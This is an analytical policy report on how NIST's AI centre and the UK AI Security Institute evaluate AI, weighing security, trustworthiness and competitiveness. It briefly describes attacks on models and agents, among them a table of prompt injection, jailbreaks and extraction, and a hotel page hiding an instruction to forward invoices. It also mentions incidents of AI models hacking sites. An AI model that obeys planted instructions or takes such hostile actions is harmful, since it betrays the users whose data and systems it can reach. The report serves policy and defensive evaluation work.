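In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf doubted the British change for a different reason. She welcomed signs that the institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned that officials could approve unready systems after superficial checks "under the banner of security". She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence. Kyle's press release had also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

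That April, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) developed the warning into a longer argument. It starts from the question of how safe a nuclear reactor has to be. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but society has to decide how much risk of death it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and a design target of one for every 100 million. He thought that in a democracy the engineer's role ended with estimating the risk.

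Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead, citing a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. Appeals to national security thus lower the standard that AI systems have to meet, including in the armed forces that those appeals were supposed to protect.

They also accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning the borrowing and weakening of engineers' terms. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models, a safety case helps to set the target, although it should show that the system meets a target derived from an accepted level of risk. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity,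 a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, while in AI the term usually means probing a model for harmful answers.

The gap in rigour can be large. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest of four grades allows failure 1 to 10 per cent of the time, and the highest no more than 0.01 per cent. A safeguard that blocked 98 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon would sound effective but reach only the lowest grade.

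This criticism is strong against anyone who treats a capability test as proof that a model is fit for use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no general test for vehicles. Similarly, a hospital or an army can learn very little from a model's score on hacking puzzles about whether to rely on it. The criticism also applies to "demonstrable risks", because the centre's mission names kinds of risk but sets no acceptable limit for any of them. Khlaaf and Myers West are also right that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards can backfire, because an attacker who corrupts a model's training data may cause the sort of malfunction that ordinary safety engineering exists to catch.

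Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence, however, concerns military AI. They discuss a Pentagon task force that evaluated AI models for defence, and the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. NIST's centre does not approve weapons, but the problem would affect its work if a military buyer took one of its evaluations as clearance, or if weak military standards spread to areas such as energy and policing, which they present as a possibility. They also treated harm from models acting autonomously as speculative, a premise that looks weaker since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face 15 months later.

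UK AISI, which they criticise by name, has a partial answer. Its researchers map the dangers of autonomous systems with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They also define a safety case in nearly the traditional way, as an argument about a system "deployed in a specified environment". But they use these methods mainly to find gaps in the controls on AI and decide which tests to build, which doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

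Traditional methods also have limits here. A safety case needs a defined use, but someone planning a chemical attack will use a general chatbot in whatever way works. Testing what the model can do is a sensible way to study that threat, as long as nobody treats the result as certification. Bringing back the word "safety" would not satisfy Khlaaf and Myers West either, since they hold AI safety organisations partly responsible for the problem.

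### Foreign threats and domestic assets

Another objection is that the centre has few staff and could assign too many of them to foreign models while American ones cause trouble. Under its mission, the centre signs voluntary agreements with American developers and gives them help "harnessing and securing" their technology, while it checks adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence. It has also published critical assessments of Chinese models. But two of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI models. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other a model hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* recounts.

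Treating American models as national assets can also mean that fewer people test them. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that this would continue, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

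The American texts treat domestic and foreign systems more evenly than this objection suggests. In his statement, Lutnick promised to look for threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the House bill would require evaluations of both. Some difference in treatment also makes sense. A hostile government may be able to force a company to hide a backdoor, and that company is unlikely to give American testers access before a release.

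The objection is harder to answer when some models are judged on demonstrated risks and others on possible backdoors. Kyle's approach avoids this. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," he wrote to Onwurah, and he told UK AISI to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights. The AI Security Institute now compares open models, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones in its cyber tests. NIST could do the same and apply one threshold to open and closed models.

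### The first tests to fund

A programme built around security would probably begin with the seven threats to AI systems that the House bill names.

| Threat | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Serialization attack | Hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, so that it runs when someone opens the file |
| Tampering | Alters a model to change how it behaves |
| Data leakage | Gets private information out of a model |
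| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in text that a model reads, as in agent hijacking |
| Extraction | Copies a model's abilities, often by questioning it many times |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards |
| Supply chain attack | Corrupts data, software or hardware that the developer gets from someone else |

Testers can try jailbreaks and prompt injection on a finished model, though deciding what counts as a successful attack takes some care. To test for supply chain attacks, they would also need to see how the developer built the model, which requires far more cooperation.

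Tests of what a model could do for an attacker would come next, and hacking tests have the strongest case for early funding. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Its planned tests included "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks and industrial systems where a model has to carry out a whole sequence of steps. In biology and chemistry, the useful test compares people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet.

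Safeguards need separate tests, since a model that could help an attacker may still refuse. UK AISI built AgentHarm partly for this purpose and found that leading models were "surprisingly compliant" with malicious requests even without a jailbreak.

The House bill does mention reliability, but as a subject on which the centre would help NIST's laboratories develop standards. The bill also lets the centre hire at most 15 experts under special rules that allow higher pay. With so few specialists, the centre would probably have to postpone testing whether a model gives patients the wrong dose, unless an attacker caused the error.

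## The case for trustworthiness and harms to the public

A hospital's AI system that recommends the wrong dose fails the first item on NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy, even if nobody attacked the system. People who want NIST to organise its work around trustworthiness would start with harms like this to members of the public, who often have no say in whether AI is used on them.

### The framework of 2023

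In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. The agency held three workshops and published two drafts for comment. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), applies to any sector and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a bank wants software to screen loan applications. Under "govern", its executives take responsibility for the system and decide how much risk the bank will accept. Under "map", staff write down what the software is for and whom it could hurt, and make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under "measure", they test it before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions like those at the bank, and record any risks they could not measure. Under "manage", they deal with the worst risks first, and correct the software or switch it off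 if it doesn't work as intended. NIST divides these four functions into 72 desired outcomes, one of which is that people can report problems and appeal against the system's results.

Much of the measuring concerns seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The hiring examples in this table are illustrations.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A failure in a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job consistently | It ranks applicants by something that does not predict how well they would work |
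| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | It recommends an unlicensed driver for a school bus |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events | An applicant raises her score by hiding instructions in her CV |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system, and someone answers for it | A rejected applicant never learns that software scored him |
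| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean | A recruiter sees a score of 42 and cannot tell why |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's control over facts about themselves | It infers that an applicant is pregnant |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users deal with discrimination and other harmful bias | It scores women below equally qualified men |

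Safety and security are only two of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, and considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable.

The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which affects decisions about fairness. NIST says that measurement can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. The framework also does not set an acceptable level of risk. Under it, organisations should define a "reasonable" level themselves where no law or industry rule does so. Khlaaf and Myers West objected to something similar in AI companies' own frameworks.

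### Harms that depend on the setting

Someone who never opens a chatbot may still have AI sort her job application, set her credit limit, decide how urgently a doctor looks at her scan or match her face to a police photograph. She isn't the user of these systems, and their developers may know little about how employers or the police use them.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that the system had wrongly matched customers to a list of suspected shoplifters, that the chain had used low-quality pictures, and that employees had followed and searched people because of false alerts. A laboratory test on clear photographs would have missed most of these problems.

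NIST describes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without anyone intending to discriminate. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative data, as when a skin-cancer model is trained on few dark-skinned patients. Systemic bias comes from institutions and the wider society, so a hiring model may learn it from the past decisions of a company that promoted mostly men. Human-cognitive bias affects how people interpret an output, as when a guard trusts an alert because it came from a computer. Testing a model by itself can find computational and statistical bias and sometimes systemic bias, but it will usually miss human-cognitive bias because the test doesn't include the people who interpret the output.

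Some scholars would rather widen the meaning of "safety" than replace it with "trustworthiness". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveys mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and finds much work on practical problems with current systems. It argues that tying safety to human extinction could exclude researchers with other concerns and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. The review is a good reason not to treat everyday harms as a distraction from "real" safety. It is less helpful for deciding how much NIST should spend on discrimination, because it emphasises technical examples such as robustness and interpretability.

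The main difficulty with this view is that NIST cannot visit every hospital and hiring office. It also concedes that using the framework will not by itself change an organisation's incentives. In the Rite Aid case, a regulator with legal powers had to step in. NIST's natural role is therefore to develop tests that regulators, buyers and companies can use in their own settings.

### ARIA's three kinds of test

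NIST's Information Technology Laboratory tried to build such tests in its ARIA programme, which began with a pilot in 2024. According to Technical.ly, about 20 people worked on it, including social scientists and statisticians, none of them full-time. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models.

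The pilot used three everyday scenarios as harmless substitutes for more serious risks. In "TV Spoilers", the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. "Meal Planner", which involved recipes that fit a person's diet, stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder", which involved travel advice, stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

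Each application then went through three levels of testing:

1. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed set of prompts to check that it did what its developer claimed. One prompt asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy.
2. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. The instructions suggested, for example, getting it to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
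3. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose of their own, such as planning a trip. They then answered a questionnaire on whether they trusted it and would follow its advice.

An application could fail by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information. A chatbot that refuses every question would pass many safety tests but be useless to the public.

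Human annotators then read and labelled 508 conversations. Even a plot spoiler can be hard to judge. In the first set of judgements, the annotators recorded 185 cases in which an application had broken a rule, 445 in which it had not, and 111 that they could not decide. NIST (2025) also reports a smaller, "calibrated" set, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations.

NIST converted the labels and questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined them in a branching structure called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). In the three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores.

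| Test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, which cover different applications and tasks. The kind of test that gave the worst score was different for each application. Fixed prompts alone would have made application A look almost free of risk and application B look much better than its users found it. For application C, the fixed prompts revealed the most risk. The pilot therefore supports using several kinds of test more than it supports field testing in particular, though three examples are very few.

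Field testers and annotators also disagreed. Testers' answers gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, while annotators gave the same kind of session 3.56. For the TV application, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 against 3.58. The two groups answered different questions, which may account for some of the gap. But people may also fail to notice when an AI system has served them badly. That would make user surveys a weak way to detect discrimination, since a rejected applicant, for example, rarely sees how the system scored everyone else.

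ARIA's largest gap is that the pilot scored only validity and reliability, although NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* had set out a plan to cover all seven characteristics in the framework. A recipe that ignores a nut allergy shows that a model has ignored a fact about its user, but it is poor evidence of whether a model marks down applicants because of their race. ARIA's construct validity for bias, or how well it measures what it is meant to measure, is therefore doubtful.

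NIST did not present ARIA as a way to certify products. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at the agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how an AI system performs. The programme has also continued through the name changes. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that one of the renamed consortium's six task groups would help build ARIA's tools for assessing risks and impacts.

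### The dispute over "ideological bias"

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (quoted in FedScoop). NIST had already included reducing "ideological bias" in a consortium agreement that March. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", the day the plan came out.

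The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the administration's main reason, that social agendas built into AI models can make their answers less accurate. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the worst of these agendas. The administration had some evidence for this concern. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after the chatbot had drawn historical figures, including America's founders, as members of other races.

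The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model puts accuracy first and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards what the order calls dogmas, such as DEI. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* notes that the rules take technical limits into account and allow exceptions for national security systems.

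Much of this fits the 2023 framework. Truth-seeking is close to validity, and the order's stated aim is to promote "trustworthy AI". Political slant is also reasonable to measure, and the administration has the centre test Chinese models for it. As with the word "safety", NIST has some reason to avoid terms that one party regards as partisan.

Critics doubted that officials could enforce neutrality impartially. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the order gives little detail on how anyone would judge neutrality, and expected opposition from digital rights groups, which have long argued that the federal government should not police online speech. Lutnick had made a similar complaint about the previous administration. Officials now have to decide which answers count as dogma, and developers that want government contracts have good reason to anticipate those officials' views.

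The effect on the framework depends largely on how literally NIST takes the instruction. The 2023 text does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate", although it does include measuring the environmental impact of training models. The plan may refer to NIST's related guidance, such as its 2024 profile on generative AI. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in a passage on the staff who manage AI risk and in a list of useful experts. NIST could delete these references and keep the separate outcome of evaluating a system for fairness and bias. If it removed that outcome too, a bank following the framework would have one less reason to check whether its software turns away good customers from one group more often than from another.

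In August 2026 NIST said it was still working on a revised version, and it does not appear to have published one by 5 December, more than 16 months after the plan. It has moved faster on security, publishing a draft guide to attacks on AI systems on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). That fits the administration's priorities, but a guide to attacks is also easier to agree on.

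In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the core structure of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their letter, which calls the framework "the cornerstone of trustworthy AI development". Companies had invested heavily in using it and valued that it was voluntary. The associations' support is good evidence that the framework is useful to companies, but weaker evidence that it protects the public.

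The same month, a partnership led by the Treasury finished a version of the framework for banks and other financial firms, even though the government wants to edit the original. The financial version keeps the four functions and adds 230 controls, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

The term "misinformation" also remains in use elsewhere at NIST. ExecutiveGov reports that another of the consortium's task groups will work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models, so that intelligence analysts can use the models. A model that misleads a patient poses much the same problem, but the research for analysts has a security agency as its sponsor.

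### When two measures of fairness conflict

Some people doubt that NIST can measure fairness, because fairness has rival definitions and choosing one is a political act. Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection.

A hypothetical bank refuses every loan applicant its model predicts will default. Two groups each have 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
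| Defaulters the model flags | 40 | 16 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Good payers the model flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of good payers the bank refuses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The model's flags are correct equally often in both groups, and it catches 80 per cent of defaulters in each, so the bank can call it fair. A good payer in group A can still object that the bank is four times as likely to refuse her as a good payer in group B.

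Suppose the bank flags 12 more good payers in group B, so that it refuses 20 per cent of good payers in both groups. Only 16 of its 32 flags in group B are then correct, or 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the other group.

A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it would still face this conflict unless its flags were never wrong. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *t* the share of those defaulters the model catches, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags then make up *pt* of the group and wrong flags *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who would repay, 1 − *p*, gives the proportion of good payers the bank refuses:

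*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*

If a model has the same true positive rate (*t*) and the same share of correct flags (*v*) for two groups, but the groups have different base rates (*p*), its false positive rate (*f*) must differ between them too, unless every flag is correct or the model catches nobody. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

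A bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to, and police records show arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. The true value of *p* may therefore be unknown, and a model can look fair by either measure even when the records are skewed.

So NIST could not honestly certify the bank's model as "fair" without saying which measure it had used and why. The framework largely reflects this, describing fairness as hard to define and different across cultures and uses. NIST can still measure fairness, because Democrats and Republicans would calculate the same 20 and 5 per cent given reliable data, even if they disagreed about what the bank should do.

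Ideological neutrality, like fairness, can be defined in several ways. If one of two politicians makes more false statements, a chatbot that corrects every falsehood will correct that politician more often, so it will be truthful but will not treat the two alike. Anyone who rejects fairness tests because fairness has several definitions would also have to reject neutrality tests.

Measuring bias separately also matters in practice, because buying a more capable model may do little to reduce discrimination. Discrim-Eval was one of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found only weakly related to capability. NIST could give the bank a method for calculating both measures on its own applicants and publishing them together. The bank, its regulators and its customers could then argue about whether to refuse more good payers in group A or accept more wrong flags in group B.

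## The case for competitiveness and adoption

A bank that cannot tell good AI lending software from bad may not buy any. People who want NIST to put competitiveness first think many American organisations are in this position, and that shared tests and standards would help them buy AI. They also expect the country whose companies write the standards to sell more AI abroad.

### How a test can widen a market

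The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can shrink when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half the AI tools on sale to hospitals are good and half are poor. A good tool saves a hospital $100,000 and costs its maker $70,000 to supply, while a poor one saves $20,000 and costs $10,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average saving, $60,000. Good tools cost more than that to supply, so their makers leave the market. Hospitals then expect poor tools and pay no more than $20,000.

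If a hospital ran its own trial for $40,000, the trial would cost more than the $30,000 that the hospital and the maker together stood to gain from a good tool. If 100 hospitals shared a $400,000 trial, each would pay $4,000. Unlike a public laboratory, a private tester might struggle to collect that money, because hospitals that hadn't paid could still learn the results.

The White House made a less formal version of this argument in its July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It said that slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models. The causes it listed included distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It called for a "try-first" culture and asked NIST to bring people together in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to speed up work on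 national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks".

The evidence that a lack of standards holds buyers back is mixed. At U.S. Treasury roundtables on AI in finance, participants asked for clearer and more consistent regulation, which NIST cannot supply. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reported in a summary of five separately prepared sector reviews that adoption was moving faster than governance in every sector, even at the most capable organisations. A company can have both problems if its staff use chatbots every day but its board will not let AI approve a loan. But if many organisations are already buying AI that they cannot check, better tests may do more to improve what they buy than to increase how much they buy.

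### Standards and foreign markets

Standards also widen a market by letting products work together. If ten companies each make an AI agent and their customers use 50 different business systems, connecting every agent to every system takes 500 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each system has to support the protocol once, which takes 60 implementations.

A company whose own design becomes the standard has little to change, while its rivals have to rebuild their products. It may also hold patents they need. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), from the organisation that coordinates private standards work in the United States, quotes the administration's intention to "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values. Lutnick went further in his mission for the centre, calling for "US dominance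 of international AI standards". ITL, NIST's computing laboratory, has a similar aim.

NIST's history suggests that American companies can gain from a standard designed abroad. In 2000, after an open international competition, the agency chose a Belgian design as the Advanced Encryption Standard. American companies built it into their products, and foreign customers had less reason to suspect that the US government had rigged the choice. International standards bodies work largely by consensus, so if the United States announces that it aims for dominance, it may find other countries' delegates harder to persuade.

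Advocates also hope that good voluntary standards will head off foreign regulation. In the same mission, the Department of Commerce told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This hope is plausible because regulators often rely on standards bodies for technical detail. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. World trade rules also generally require countries to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. An American method of measuring accuracy could therefore come into use in Europe, and an American company might have to test its product only once. But a good standard does not remove a legal duty or help a company whose product the law bans.

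### The centre's priorities in March 2026

NIST's slides for its advisory committee, dated 27 March 2026, list five focus areas for the centre under the name of its chief of staff, Andrew Kane. The examples in the right-hand column come from elsewhere in the slides and from Lutnick's mission.

| Focus area | Related work |
|---|---|
| Spread AI through the American economy | Roundtables on barriers to using AI in health care, finance and education |
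| Shape international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI | Opposing foreign rules that the Commerce Department considers burdensome |
| Track competition between the United States and China | Evaluations of Chinese models |
| Support the secure deployment of American AI | Guidelines on the security of agents |
| Protect American AI from adversaries | Guidelines on preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers |

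The centre tracks how widely American businesses use AI, partly with private data from outside organisations. This would be much harder to justify as safety work than the centre's work on secure deployment. However, the model tests in the same slides mostly concern general ability, national security and attacks on agents. The competitiveness framing is easier to see in the centre's meetings, guidelines and partnerships.

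NIST was also designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, aimed at large productivity gains, and has centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Testers can measure such gains much as they measure how far AI helps people develop a weapon, by comparing people who have AI with people who do not. Better methods from the draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) could therefore improve both kinds of measurement.

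### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The centre launched its largest project on adoption, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that without reliable agents and common ways to connect them, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". An agent that books business trips, for example, needs to use a calendar, an airline's website and a company credit card.

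NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three "pillars":

1. For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep American leadership in international bodies.
2. For community-led protocols, NIST looks for obstacles to communication between different companies' agents, and the National Science Foundation invests in open-source software and its security.
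3. For research, NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security evaluations, partly so that consumers can compare products.

Interoperability is the clearest example of something a safety programme would probably not measure. Two agents could be safe and still fail to work together because they use incompatible message formats. A tester might check whether one company's agent can order from another company's shop, and whether the customer's spending limit still applies there.

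NIST began by asking for advice. The centre requested information on new threats to agent security, ways to measure security and ways to limit what agents can reach, and received about 400 submissions. ITL's cybersecurity centre published a separate concept paper on identity and authorisation, or how a system identifies which agent is acting and determines what it may do. Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* lists several existing standards the project might reuse, including OAuth, which lets a person give one application limited access to another without sharing a password.

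Industry groups mostly wanted practical help without new obligations. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute proposed a "nutrition label", a standard set of facts that a bank could check before doing business with a supplier, with more detail for riskier uses (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, also favoured industry-led standards. According to Executive Gov, it had already warned that very capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and cause a chain of errors in automated work. This warning is also a safety argument, because such failures can happen without an attacker.

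Buyers may still write such guidelines into contracts, and the law firm Pillsbury thinks regulators could come to expect the firms they supervise to follow them. A small company could then lose a bank's business for not following guidelines that its larger competitors had the staff to help write.

NIST's later output has been more critical of industry than the launch announcement might suggest. In August 2026 NIST complained that early users of agents were "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. It named bad habits such as sharing credentials and asking people to approve so many actions that they stop paying attention.

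NIST published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October, drawing on more than 600 responses to the concept paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that, under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only as much access as it needs for as long as it needs it. People should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

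These principles are meant to limit agent hijacking, including "confused deputy" attacks, in which an attacker tricks an agent into using access that the attacker lacks. For example, if a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to forward a company's invoices, a booking agent that can open the company's email might follow it. An agent with access only to the calendar and the booking site could not forward them. The same restriction would limit the damage if the agent took a harmful action without an attack, so work intended to promote adoption can also improve safety.

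NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten principles. It plans to run demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a detailed practice guide. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival AI companies were already working on their own common protocols to make agents compatible. That weakens the case for NIST designing the protocols, but companies may still benefit from an outside body that tests whether products follow them securely.

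### Testing AI at work

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government. In 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try different AI models. GSA describes it as a way to discover useful applications before deciding what to buy. On 18 March 2026 the centre agreed to help evaluate the models on USAi.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises methods for testing "performance, security, and functionality within real-world user workflows". CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in federal offices, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Smith's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that the work includes tools for measuring performance after an agency starts using a system.

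A workflow test can lead to a different conclusion than a benchmark. Suppose an official takes 20 minutes to answer a letter. With AI, she spends 2 minutes getting a draft and 6 minutes checking it. If one letter in ten still goes out with a mistake that takes an hour to fix, the mistakes add an average of 6 minutes per letter, for a total of 14, so AI saves 6 minutes. If one letter in five has such a mistake, the total rises to 20 minutes and AI saves no time.

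A safety programme would assess how badly the mistakes could hurt someone. It might not record the official's time, which an agency needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the software. The danger is that the agency considers only the time saved. In the example, the hour includes the official's work correcting a letter, but doesn't reflect the harm to a family that could not pay its rent because the letter wrongly stopped its benefits.

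GSA says the partnership aims to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". A good test should sometimes lead an agency not to buy. Neither agency's announcement sets a minimum passing score for models, though the checklists could still set one.

The centre has also tried to learn what stops organisations from using AI. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited organisations in health care, finance and education to describe their difficulties in a page or less, for workshops in April 2026. NIST wanted examples of successes as well as failures, which should make the results more useful. But it particularly encouraged responses from people who buy, evaluate or install AI, and they may not know why a patient or a pupil would object. In the slides, NIST promised a plan for evaluations that would lower the barriers, but it does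 not appear to have published one by 5 December.

In May 2026, Stevie Bergman, the centre's head of applied systems, described the buyer's question as "which should I adopt, which is best for my use cases". In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, her colleague Jesse Dunietz pointed out that most organisations still deploy older predictive systems, and that standards bodies had barely worked out how to evaluate those. A programme meant to help ordinary buyers might therefore spend less on the newest agents and more on predictive systems already in use, such as those that sort loan applications.

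### Promoting an industry and reporting its faults

Lutnick made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government and told it to find vulnerabilities in industry's products. Critics can reasonably doubt that one body will do both jobs well. A damaging report on an American model could slow its adoption, help a Chinese competitor and annoy the developer, whose cooperation the centre needs for its next test. Edwards reported that the centre had renegotiated its existing testing agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the action plan, so the people who set the promotional goals also influence the terms of testing.

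The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known warning against asking one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. Congress gave it both jobs for commercial nuclear power in 1954. In 1964 the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor might have. Reactors had become much larger, and the new estimates were worse. The commission did not publish the update, and the public saw the papers only in 1973.

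The commission had tried to manage the conflict internally. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff a separate director who reported directly to the commissioners. This did not satisfy critics, who by the early 1970s were also accusing the commission of neglecting research on emergency reactor cooling. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development went to a separate agency.

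The comparison with NIST is limited because the Atomic Energy Commission could license a reactor, while NIST cannot license a model. But the problem with the Brookhaven study was that the Commission withheld information, and an agency without legal powers can do that too. The centre shares evaluation results confidentially with leading American developers under its agreements with them, but it has published critical reports on Chinese models. Confidentiality gives a developer time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but it also makes favouritism hard for outsiders to detect.

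Separation does not guarantee independence either. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the new nuclear regulator. Moving AI testing to another agency would achieve little if the new testers still depended on developers' goodwill for access.

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that for more than a century NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have served industry without regulating it. A laboratory that wants companies to trust its measurements has good reason to be accurate, and NIST has sometimes given companies unwelcome results. In 2019 it published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms and named the 99 developers. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Companies continued to submit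 their products, partly because a good result helped sell them.

A finding that hurts a politically connected business can bring political pressure on the agency, as it did in 1953. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had found that AD-X2, a powder sold to extend the life of car batteries, did not work. The maker complained, and Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, objecting that its scientists had ignored "the play of the market place". Scientists protested until Weeks backed down, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences upheld the bureau's work. The bureau's reputation saved Astin's job, and he stayed until 1969.

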